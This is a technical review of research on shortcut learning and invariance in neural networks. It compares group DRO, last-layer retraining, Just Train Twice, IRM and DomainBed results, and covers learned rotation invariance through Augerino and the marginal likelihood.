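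The Waterbirds models were linear classifiers trained on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations. Models large enough to fit every training image had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%. On CelebA, where gender is the shortcut for hair colour, worst-group error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and over 60% for the networks that fitted every training image. On both datasets, average error fell as the models grew.

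Their explanation is that a large model can reach zero training error in many ways, and training favours those that require less memorisation. They illustrated this with 3,000 artificial examples, 10% of which were exceptions to the shortcut. The shortcut was easy to read from the input, but the invariant features were so noisy that even the best rule based on them would get about 16% of examples wrong. A model that relies on the shortcut therefore has to memorise 300 examples, while one that relies on the invariant features has to memorise about 480. Worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off at around 55% for large models. When half the examples were exceptions, so that the shortcut would have required memorising 1,500 of them, large models did better than small ones.

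Reweighting does little for a model that fits every example, since its loss is close to zero in every group whatever the weights. Discarding data works better. If we cut every group to the size of the smallest, relying on the shortcut no longer reduces the number of examples the network has to memorise. On CelebA, this left 3.4% of the training data, yet a large network's worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model, and average error was about the same.

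The effect of size appeared under reweighting; with plain ERM, worst-group error was high at every size. These results therefore don't show that larger networks generally rely more on shortcuts. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off under ERM between reliance on a shortcut and test loss. On new data from the training distribution, a shortcut can improve predictions, as the gauge does in the river regression.

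### Replacing the average with the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ the largest L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. The version that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019 keeps a weight for each group. At every step, it increases the weight of groups with a high loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, and updates the network using the weighted gradients. A group therefore gains influence until its loss falls.

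In the river regression, minimising the worst valley's error moved the predictor further from invariance, because the gauge was useful in both valleys. The Waterbirds groups instead combine the label with the background, so a rule based only on the background gets every image wrong in two of the four groups and has a very high worst-group loss. Defining the groups this way requires knowing the shortcut and recording its value for every training image.

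Group DRO also has little effect once a network can memorise the whole training set. With standard settings, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds but left it at 41.1% on CelebA. Making weight decay 10,000 times stronger on Waterbirds stopped the network from fitting every training image. Worst-group accuracy then rose to 84.6% with group DRO but fell to 21.3% with ERM, because a network that can't fit every example gets some wrong, and with ERM those are the rare ones.

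Small groups are easier to memorise, so a further experiment added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. This raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%. In a wider search over settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, compared with 88.0% for reweighting and 63.7% for ERM. Group DRO's average accuracy was 93.5%, against 97.0% for ERM.

The group labels don't have to be perfect. On CelebA, the researchers replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM.

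### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of features from earlier layers. A network might misclassify a waterbird in a forest because it hasn't learned useful features of the bird, or because the last layer gives those features too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found evidence for the second explanation in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

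They first trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94.0% with the same birds on a plain grey background. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. They also found that a network's score for a complete image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. For example, if a bird adds 2 to the waterbird score and a forest subtracts 3, the network gives the wrong answer even though it responded correctly to the bird.

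Their method, deep feature reweighting, corrects the weights as follows:

1. Train the whole network with ERM, without using group labels.
2. Freeze all the layers except the last, and record the features they produce for a set of held-out images.
3. Keep all the held-out images from the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others. For Waterbirds, this leaves about 500 images.
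4. Fit a new last layer to these features using logistic regression, with an L1 penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
5. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random selections, and average the resulting weights.

The table compares worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. The labels in MultiNLI show whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and those in CivilComments show whether an online comment is toxic.

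| Dataset | Shortcut | ERM | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Mentions of demographic groups | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Retraining the last layer did about as well as group DRO, although it used group labels only for the held-out data. On Waterbirds, retraining lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background no longer helped as much on ordinary images.

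The earlier layers didn't change, so their features must already have contained the information about the birds. The network could not have learned this information from the small balanced set, because when Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on that set, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions in 2022. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov and colleagues found that features from ERM are highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as group DRO. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a network trained with ERM does well in a new domain if its last layer is retrained on labelled data from that domain. They called this "cheating" because the domain is supposed to be new.

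This evidence qualifies the claim that standard training gives networks little incentive to learn invariances. In these cases, the networks had features for the mechanism, but ERM did too little to make them rely on those features alone.

### Where the features came from

The networks in these experiments learned to classify ImageNet photographs before training on Waterbirds, so their bird features may come from ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by varying the networks' starting weights. Each cell shows worst-group accuracy before and after retraining the last layer.

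| Earlier training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| The dataset only | 6.9% → 53.9% | 39.8% → 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% after | 73.1% after |

On Waterbirds, the ImageNet features alone were almost sufficient. Without them, retraining the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence about what ERM teaches a network. CelebA is stronger evidence because a network that started from random weights learned most of the necessary features. CelebA also has about 34 times as many training images.

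Kirichenko and colleagues found further evidence in networks that had not been pretrained. They used images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above an object that was harder to recognize. The label depended on the object, and the digit was the shortcut. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a network whose last layer was then retrained could identify the object almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut.

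When the digit always matched the object, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0% before retraining. Retraining the last layer recovered a lot of information about some of the objects, but this alone doesn't prove that the networks had learned about them. As a control, the researchers trained networks only to distinguish 0 from 1, then retrained the last layer on the objects. These networks reached 92.5% accuracy in distinguishing 7 from 9, 92.1% for coats and dresses, and 61.4% for cars and trucks. The networks trained on the complete images did clearly better only for 7 and 9. Features learned for distinguishing 0 from 1 could therefore account for the results on clothes and vehicles.

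A network may therefore need exceptions to learn difficult features from scratch. Last-layer retraining assumes that networks learn the mechanism's features even when they mostly use the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this assumption still lacks a theoretical justification, and their XOR theorem describes a case where it fails.

Retraining the last layer also works better on held-out data than on data the network has already seen. With a balanced set drawn from the original training data, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments, compared with 88.3% and 70.1% with held-out data. Memorisation probably explains much of this gap, since a network may produce different features for exceptions it has memorised than for new ones. When Kirichenko and colleagues withheld the exceptions from the first stage and used them only to retrain the last layer, accuracy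 rose to 89.0% and 66.5%, which supports this explanation.

Retraining the last layer can't always remove a shortcut, even with suitable data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit with texture. On images whose shape and texture indicate different objects, a standard ImageNet network classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

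### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice tries to find the exceptions without group labels for the training data. It assumes that a network learns the shortcut first, so the examples it still misclassifies early in training are mostly exceptions. Liu and colleagues train a network briefly with ERM, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and then train a second network on a dataset that repeats those examples many times. The first round of training must stop early because a network that has memorised the training set leaves no errors to collect.

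This raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. However, the researchers chose the settings using group labels on a validation set. When they chose them by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5% and 40.6%. The method therefore still depends on someone knowing what the shortcut is.

The first network's errors only partly support the assumption. They included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19% of the errors but only 1.2% of the training set. But the figures also imply that more than half the errors were waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network missed these because waterbirds are rare. Repeating them helped, since leaving them out lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Replacing every collected image with a random one from the same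 group lowered it only to 86.0%, so the method seems to work mainly by changing the balance between groups rather than by finding particular images that are hard to learn.

### Two shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one deliberate shortcut, but real photographs can have many. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues created the UrbanCars dataset to study two shortcuts together. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image also has a city or country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both fail to match in only 0.25%.

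The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls, compared with accuracy on the training mixture, when one or both shortcuts are misleading.

| Training method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
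| Last layer retrained, background labels | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last layer retrained, both labels | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Just Train Twice, first network stopped after 1 epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first network stopped after 2 epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

Group DRO with background labels made the network rely much less on the background but more than doubled the accuracy lost to a misleading object. Balancing the backgrounds still leaves the object matching the car in 95% of images, so the network can lower its loss by relying on the object. Retraining the last layer had the same but smaller side effect. Even with both labels, accuracy fell by 45.2 points when both shortcuts were misleading, so the last layer was probably not the only problem.

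The result of Just Train Twice depended on when the first network stopped training. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), that network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%, so its errors were mostly on images with a misleading background. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%, and the method reduced reliance on the object while increasing reliance on the background. The assumption that the shortcut is learned first is too imprecise when there are two shortcuts that the network learns at different times.

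Li and colleagues avoided this trade-off by training several last layers, each on images altered to disrupt a different shortcut, and combining their predictions. Accuracy then fell by only 5.9 points when both shortcuts were misleading. But this method requires people to list the shortcuts, and they may not know them all. The same researchers discovered that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

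## Image benchmarks with several domains: does using environment labels beat pooling?

Group DRO needed labels for the shortcut on Waterbirds, but engineers often know only which source each image came from. If pooling is the main reason networks miss invariances, methods that use the source as an environment label should still beat ERM on real data.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with 13 other methods using DomainBed, a software package that covers seven image datasets:

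- Coloured MNIST and Rotated MNIST contain handwritten digits whose colours or angles differ between domains.
- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet show objects in different styles, such as photographs and sketches.
- VLCS combines photographs from four older datasets.
- Terra Incognita contains camera-trap pictures of animals at different locations.

In each experiment, the researchers kept one domain for testing and trained on the others. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of a penalty. They ran the whole study three times and trained 58,000 networks in total. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, except on the digits.

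The table gives average accuracy on the test domains for three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of their features. Here, Group DRO treats each domain as a group, so it has no information about shortcuts within a domain.

| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen by leaving one domain out | Chosen on test domain |
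|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

The paper concludes that no method beats ERM by more than one point, although CORAL's lead in the middle column is 1.8 points. None of the improvements was statistically significant, but three repetitions are too few to detect small differences. IRM trails ERM mostly because of DomainNet, where it scored 33.9% against ERM's 40.9%. On the other six datasets, both averaged about 71%.

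The choice of network mattered more than the choice of training method. On the five datasets tested with ResNet-50, ERM's average accuracy was about five points higher with that network than with an 18-layer one.

### Choosing a model without the test domain

The first way of choosing settings is to hold back a fifth of the images from each training domain and pick the network with the highest accuracy on them. Leaving one domain out means training without each training domain in turn, measuring accuracy on the omitted domain, and choosing the settings with the highest average accuracy. Choosing on the test domain isn't possible in practice, so it only shows what a method could achieve with well-chosen settings.

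| Settings chosen | Coloured digits, ERM | Coloured digits, IRM | Camera traps, ERM | Camera traps, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On training domains | 51.5% | 52.0% | 46.1% | 47.6% |
| By leaving one domain out | 36.7% | 40.3% | 41.4% | 41.2% |
| On test domain | 57.8% | 67.7% | 53.0% | 50.5% |

The coloured digits show why this choice matters. When the test domain is the one with reversed colours, a network that classifies by colour scores about 85% on held-out images from the training domains, while one that classifies by shape scores at most 75%. Choosing a network by its accuracy on the training domains therefore favours the one that uses colour, which scores 10% on the test domain.

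When the reversed domain is one of the training domains, colour predicts the pooled labels poorly, so ERM should learn shape and score about 73%. Two scores of 73% and one of 10% average 52%, which is almost exactly what ERM and IRM achieved.

ERM scored 36.7%, the average of 50%, 50% and 10%, when settings were chosen by leaving one domain out. With two training domains, this procedure trains on one and checks accuracy on the other. If the colours are reversed between them, a network that relies on colour scores 20% or less, while one that learned nothing scores 50%. The procedure may therefore have picked settings that prevented the network from learning.

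Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the methods behave like ERM under some settings, for example when the penalty is close to zero. Choosing settings by accuracy on the training domains tends to favour these, so IRM's tie with ERM in the first row doesn't show that its penalty is useless. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM beat ERM by almost ten points on the coloured digits but still lost on the camera traps. Better selection alone would therefore not make IRM better than ERM on every dataset.

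### Comparisons since DomainBed

*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) reports a comparison more favourable to environment labels, again with ResNet-50. The comparison includes Spawrious, a set of synthetic dog pictures in which the breeds' typical backgrounds change between training and test. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, hard |
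|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 54.9% |
| IRM | 64.6% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 35.2% |
| CORAL | 59.2% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 53.7% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 85.4% | 87.6% | 55.4% |

The large gains in the first two columns may not come from the methods themselves. ERM sampled its training images at random, while the other three methods sampled equally from every environment. ERM's score on Waterbirds is also far below the 60% to 75% in earlier studies. Medina and colleagues also chose when to stop training partly by worst-group accuracy, which requires labels for the shortcut. On the hard version of Spawrious, no method in the table clearly beat ERM.

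Larger pretrained networks have raised scores considerably. HyperAI's leaderboard *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita* lists 69.6% accuracy for a method using ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, compared with DomainBed's 46.1% for ERM. But the leaderboard's entries differ in network, pretraining data and training method, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of environment labels. A network pretrained on enough data may also have seen images much like those in the test domain, in which case the domain isn't new to it. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, the researcher Olawale Salaudeen criticises the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment.

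### When ERM and IRM have the same target

One explanation for ERM's strong results is that most of these domains change the images but not the rule that connects image and label. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, analyse this case, called covariate shift. If the average label for a given input is the same in every environment, ERM and IRM approach the same predictor as the data grow. They also need similar amounts of data. For ERM to come within ν of the lowest expected loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

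(8L²/ν²) log(2|H|/δ)

examples, where |H| is the number of candidate predictors and L is the largest possible loss. For IRM, the 2 inside the logarithm becomes a 4, and there must also be enough examples to estimate the penalty. With 1,000 candidates, L = 1, ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 8,500 examples for ERM and 9,000 for IRM.

When the shortcut is an effect of the label, as in the river regression, or shares a hidden cause with the label, ERM stays biased even with infinite data, while IRM can approach the invariant predictor. However, the proof needs on the order of n^p environments, where n is the number of inputs and p is the degree of the polynomial that generates the data. In experiments on four versions of the coloured digits, IRM did much better than ERM on the three with such shortcuts. Neither had a clear advantage on the fourth, which tested covariate shift.

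In the first version of their DomainBed paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that only in Coloured MNIST does the domain affect the true relation between image and label. This fits the explanation well, but covariate shift doesn't guarantee that ERM will succeed. Waterbirds is also a case of covariate shift, since a waterbird is still a waterbird in a forest, yet networks trained with ERM misclassified at least a quarter of the waterbirds on land. The theory compares the predictors that ERM and IRM approach with enough data. It doesn't cover a network that learns a shortcut first and then memorises the exceptions.

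Pooling can also remove a shortcut if some training domains reverse it. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes an experiment that added a fourth domain to the coloured digits. Accuracy in the worst domain came much closer to the median when colour contradicted the label in 80% of the new domain's images, but a large gap remained when colour matched the label in 70% of them. With the domain that reverses the shortcut in the training pool, colour matches the label in only about 63% of images, so shape becomes the better guide.

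### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts

Another explanation is that using shortcuts rarely lowers a network's score on these benchmarks. On many of them, models that are more accurate on i.i.d. test data are also more accurate in new domains, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern occurs because the new domains don't change the shortcuts enough to make them harmful. They derive the conditions under which a change of domain reveals reliance on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined had the pattern.

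With the coloured digits, for example, a rule based on colour beats the ideal shape rule in any test domain where colour matches the label in more than 75% of images. If every test domain were like that, networks that used colour would score higher. ERM's success would then be evidence that the shortcut still worked, but little evidence that the network had learned the mechanism. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural events that break old correlations, such as a pandemic.

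An average can also hide harmful shortcuts that a benchmark does contain. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test domains of widely used benchmarks for groups of images on which accuracy on the line fails. In some cases, they found that more than half of the test images belonged to a group on which models with higher i.i.d. accuracy did worse. A search like this could find some groups by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the images in each group also had related content.

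Models can fail on a new domain for reasons other than shortcuts. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) lists four sources of error: underfitting the training set, features that don't separate the classes in the test domain, a mismatch between training and test features, and a classifier that isn't invariant. Penalizing differences between training domains doesn't directly address the first two, and may make underfitting worse.

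### Causal features against all features

As in the river regression, an invariant predictor may do worse than ERM if the invariant features contain too little information. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks that used tabular data instead of images and covered health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used prior research to pick the inputs that almost certainly influence the label, along with a larger set that might. For diabetes, they classified sex, education, marital status and former smoking as causal, and high blood pressure as an effect.

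Models that used every input were more accurate than models restricted to causal inputs in all 16 tasks, both in the original domains and in new ones. When the domain changed, their accuracy fell no more than that of the restricted models. Adding inputs that are effects of the label to the causal inputs improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and other methods designed to find causal relations, including the AND-mask, typically did about as well as ordinary models restricted to the causal inputs.

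The result is partly due to the small number of causal inputs. In the task of predicting hospital deaths, only 5 of 7,491 inputs counted as causal, and another 1,440 as possibly causal. Leaving out the rest discards a lot of information, so the domains would have to differ greatly before the smaller set gave more accurate predictions. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal inputs gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. They argue that data like theirs are unlikely to meet the assumptions of the theory behind causal prediction.

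*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that several of the supposedly causal inputs had an unstable relation to the label, while some non-causal inputs had a stable one. On this view, the experiments show that the assumptions of causal prediction failed, but they don't test whether invariant predictors generalise better. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it is less helpful to engineers, because they can't check which relations will hold in a domain they haven't seen.

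### Label noise

*Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) shows that label noise also makes ERM rely more on shortcuts when data are limited.

The reason may be the number of images a network would have to memorise. Suppose colour matches the true label in 85% of images. With no wrong labels, a network that relies on colour has to memorise the other 15%, while one that relies on shape has nothing to memorise. If we flip 25% of the labels at random, the colour network has to memorise 32.5% of the images and the shape network 25%, which halves the advantage of shape from 15 to 7.5 percentage points. In the original coloured digits, colour follows the flipped label instead, so the noise makes colour the easier choice.

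Qiao and Low found that methods designed for several domains resist label noise better than ERM. This resistance helped the methods on synthetic data but didn't reliably improve accuracy on real benchmarks. Qiao and Low suggest that ERM's problem with shortcuts may be less pronounced in practice. Label noise therefore helps to explain why IRM does well on the coloured digits, but it doesn't predict which method will be more accurate on ordinary photographs.

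Removing label noise first is difficult when there are several domains. According to *Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025), mislabelled examples and examples from a different domain have similar features and losses. A filter for wrong labels could therefore discard correctly labelled images from an unusual domain, which may be the images that contradict a shortcut.

### Environments built to expose a shortcut

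If the benchmarks are the problem, IRM should do better when the shortcut clearly varies between environments. Grunenwald and colleagues tested this with book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They created shortcuts by inserting words that depended on the label, by giving the shortcut and the label a hidden common cause, or by selecting examples in which the two matched. In most cases, the shortcut matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. They reversed this relationship in the test data.

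IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. With inserted words in book reviews, for example, accuracy was 67.2% for IRM and 11.7% for ERM. On data like the training set, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate, because it did not use a shortcut that still worked there. IRM often started to help even when the shortcut's strength differed only slightly between the two training environments.

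They also used a naturally occurring shortcut, the association between gender and profession in a collection of biographies. They resampled them so that gender matched the typical profession in 99% of the biographies in one environment and 80% in the other. When the association was reversed, accuracy over ten pairs of professions averaged 78.8% for IRM and 43.4% for ERM.

The gain was much smaller for film reviews, where the shortcut was an actor's name, which may carry some meaning of its own. A moderate penalty raised accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times stronger made the model much less sensitive to the name but lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

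These results show that environment labels can be very useful, but the researchers had to know the shortcut to build suitable environments. Grunenwald and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models judged whether one sentence follows from another. In that study, IRM helped little when the environments were ordinary genres of text and more when they differed in a known bias. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, so their experiments test which existing features a classifier uses and don't show whether IRM would help a network learn better ones.

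### Modelling the environment

The invariant features that IRM looks for may not exist. If doctors at two hospitals use different criteria for pneumonia, the same X-ray can have different labels. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, propose a model that gives each environment its own adjustment. For a yes-or-no label, a typical version is

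P(y = 1 | x, e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β·f(x) + γ_e)))

where f(x) is a set of features from a neural network, β contains their weights, and γ_e is the adjustment for environment e. The adjustments follow a normal distribution with mean zero, whose variance the model estimates from the data. If β·f(x) = −0.5 for an X-ray, the probability of a positive diagnosis is 38% in a hospital with γ_e = 0 and 62% in one with γ_e = 1.

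A new hospital's adjustment is unknown, so the model averages over its possible values. For yes-or-no labels, the model then predicts yes whenever β·f(x) is at least zero.

Under ERM, a network can lower its loss by recognising a hospital's scanner if that hospital diagnoses pneumonia more often. Recognising the scanner should help much less once the adjustment γ_e accounts for the difference between hospitals, because every image from the same hospital gets the same adjustment.

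Slavutsky and Blei report that their model beat ERM, IRM and two related methods in simulations, on a version of the coloured digits, and on tissue images from new hospitals. It also had the highest accuracy in four tasks predicting the activity of molecules, but these results are less convincing. In one task, it scored 86.6% against 64.9% for ERM, with no variation between repetitions to three decimal places. This could happen if the model almost always predicted the more common outcome. If that outcome makes up 86.6% of the test data, assigning it a probability of 86.6% for every molecule would give an average log loss of 0.39, slightly better than the model's 0.43.

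The method is designed to predict well on average across new environments, rather than in the worst one. With data from enough environments and a sufficiently flexible network, ERM would approach the same target, because minimising the pooled loss also gives the best average prediction. Any advantage from modelling the environment should therefore be largest when there are few training environments.

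## Rotated digits: whether training can discover a symmetry

The cases so far concern relations that hold across environments. Rotated digits test the other kind of invariance, a symmetry. Engineers usually build the symmetry into the network or use data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples. Both methods require knowing the symmetry in advance. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) points out that augmentation also relies on a precise combination of transformations and settings, which people have to tune by hand.

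It would be more convenient if training could find the symmetry. A common test is rotated MNIST, in which each handwritten digit appears at a random angle. A 2 remains a 2 at any angle, but a 6 rotated far enough looks like a 9, so the right amount of invariance depends on the data.

### An adjustable range of rotation

One approach is to give the network a parameter r for how much rotation to ignore. If f is an ordinary network and R_φ turns an image by the angle φ, the adjustable network is

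f_r(x) = average of f(R_φ x) over all φ between −r and r

At r = 0, this is the ordinary network. At r = 180°, the average covers the full circle, so every rotated version of an image gets exactly the same output. In between, the invariance is only approximate. With r = 90°, for example, the averages for an upright image and its 90° rotation share only half their angles.

The program estimates the average from a few random angles. It gets each angle by multiplying r by a random number between −1 and 1, so backpropagation can compute how the loss changes with r. Gradient descent can then adjust r and the weights together. Most of the experiments below have five more such parameters, for shifts, scaling and shear.

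However, minimizing the training loss does not push r to increase. A sufficiently flexible network could compute the same function as f_r with r = 0, so the lowest possible loss at r = 0 is at least as low as at any other value. If the network can fit every training image without averaging, a larger r cannot lower the loss further. It can raise the loss, because the same weights must fit many versions of each image and the random angles add noise.

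Experiments agree with this argument. The digits appeared at every angle, but the loss didn't lead the network to ignore the angle. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (Immer, van der Ouderaa et al., 2022) trained a network on fully rotated MNIST with all six parameters starting at zero, and the parameters stayed at zero. *Last Layer Marginal Likelihood for Invariance Learning* (Schwöbel, Ober et al., 2022) tried two starting points, and the learned ranges collapsed both times.

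The model with the lower training error sometimes does worse on new data. Schwöbel and colleagues compared two models on a small regression problem, one unconstrained and one constrained to give the same answer for x and −x. The unconstrained model had a lower squared error on the training data (0.047 against 0.100) but a higher error on new data (0.572 against 0.235).

### Augerino's added push

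The simplest remedy is to reward larger ranges directly. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (Benton, Finzi and colleagues, 2020) does this by subtracting a small multiple of the squared ranges from the training loss. The method, Augerino, relies on the loss staying almost flat until the rotations change the right answer, then rising steeply. Even a small reward should then widen the range up to that point and no further.

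They tested this on pictures of two video-game characters, where the label depended on both the character and whether it was the right way up. Every picture was within 45° of upright or upside down, so a further turn of up to 45° never changed the label, but a larger one sometimes did. Augerino learned a range close to the correct one whether the starting range was too narrow or too wide. When the task was to predict the angle of a rotated face, where any invariance to rotation would be harmful, the range shrank to 0.003 radians, or about 0.2°.

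On rotated MNIST, Augerino reached 98.9% test accuracy. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, it reached 93.8% when it averaged over four transformed copies of each image, compared with 92.6% for the usual hand-chosen augmentation and 90.6% for no augmentation. With a single copy, it reached 92.2%, so some of the gain may come from the averaging.

Benton and colleagues measured the flat loss on a network that had already learned, through training with Augerino, to recognise the characters at those angles. A network that has not yet learned this may have a higher loss when r increases, so the flat loss doesn't necessarily conflict with the runs in which the range collapsed. Benton and colleagues also got good results on CIFAR-10 without any push, which suggests that the ranges don't always collapse, although adding the push improved accuracy.

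A more basic objection is that people supply the incentive, and the push works only if a larger parameter means more invariance. When Immer and colleagues replaced each range with its reciprocal, Augerino failed because the same push now made the ranges smaller. They also found that the learned range depended on the strength of the push for digits rotated by up to 90° in either direction, whereas Benton and colleagues had found that the strength hardly mattered. Choosing the strength may therefore require a separate validation set, which Augerino was meant to avoid.

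### The marginal likelihood

A different objective can favor a symmetry without a hand-made reward. van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood*, choose the invariance that gives the training labels the highest probability averaged over all possible weights:

p(D | r) = ∫ p(D | θ, r) p(θ) dθ

Here D is the training data, θ is the network's weights, and p(θ) is the prior, or how plausible each setting of the weights is before training. Ordinary training searches for one setting that fits the data well. The marginal likelihood is high only if a large share of the plausible settings fit the data well.

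For example, suppose the data consist of eight rotated copies of one digit, all labelled "even", and that an unconstrained model with random weights labels each copy as if by a separate coin flip. It gets all eight labels right with probability 1/256. An invariant model has to give all eight copies the same label, so it gets them all right with probability 1/2. Both models can fit the data perfectly with suitable weights, so both can reach the same training loss, but the marginal likelihood is 128 times as high for the invariant one. If rotation did change the label, the invariant model could not fit the data and its marginal likelihood would be zero. Real networks give less extreme results, since they tend to treat slightly rotated copies alike anyway.

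We can also write the marginal likelihood as a product:

p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of the next label given the earlier ones. Van der Wilk and colleagues therefore describe the marginal likelihood as a measure of how well earlier parts of the data predict later parts. In the coin-flip example, the invariant model guesses the first label and then predicts the other seven with certainty. In the small regression problem above, the symmetric model's marginal likelihood was about 2.6 times as high as the other model's, even though its training error was higher.

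van der Wilk and colleagues worked with Gaussian processes, a type of model for which good approximations to this integral exist. When they rotated digits by up to 90° and asked the model to tell odd from even, it approximately recovered the range. With rotations of up to 180°, it underestimated the range. On the full ten-digit task with fully rotated images, models with a hand-set rotation range did better than models that had to learn it. The marginal likelihood was also higher for the hand-set range, so the objective identified the better model but the optimiser didn't find it.

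### The Laplace approximation, term by term

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large neural network. Immer and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which treats the function inside the integral as a bell-shaped peak around the trained weights θ*:

log p(D | r) ≈ log p(D | θ*, r) + log p(θ*) − ½ log |H/2π|

The first term, the training loss with its sign reversed, measures how well the trained network fits the data. The second depends on how plausible the weights are under the prior. With a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, this term acts like weight decay.

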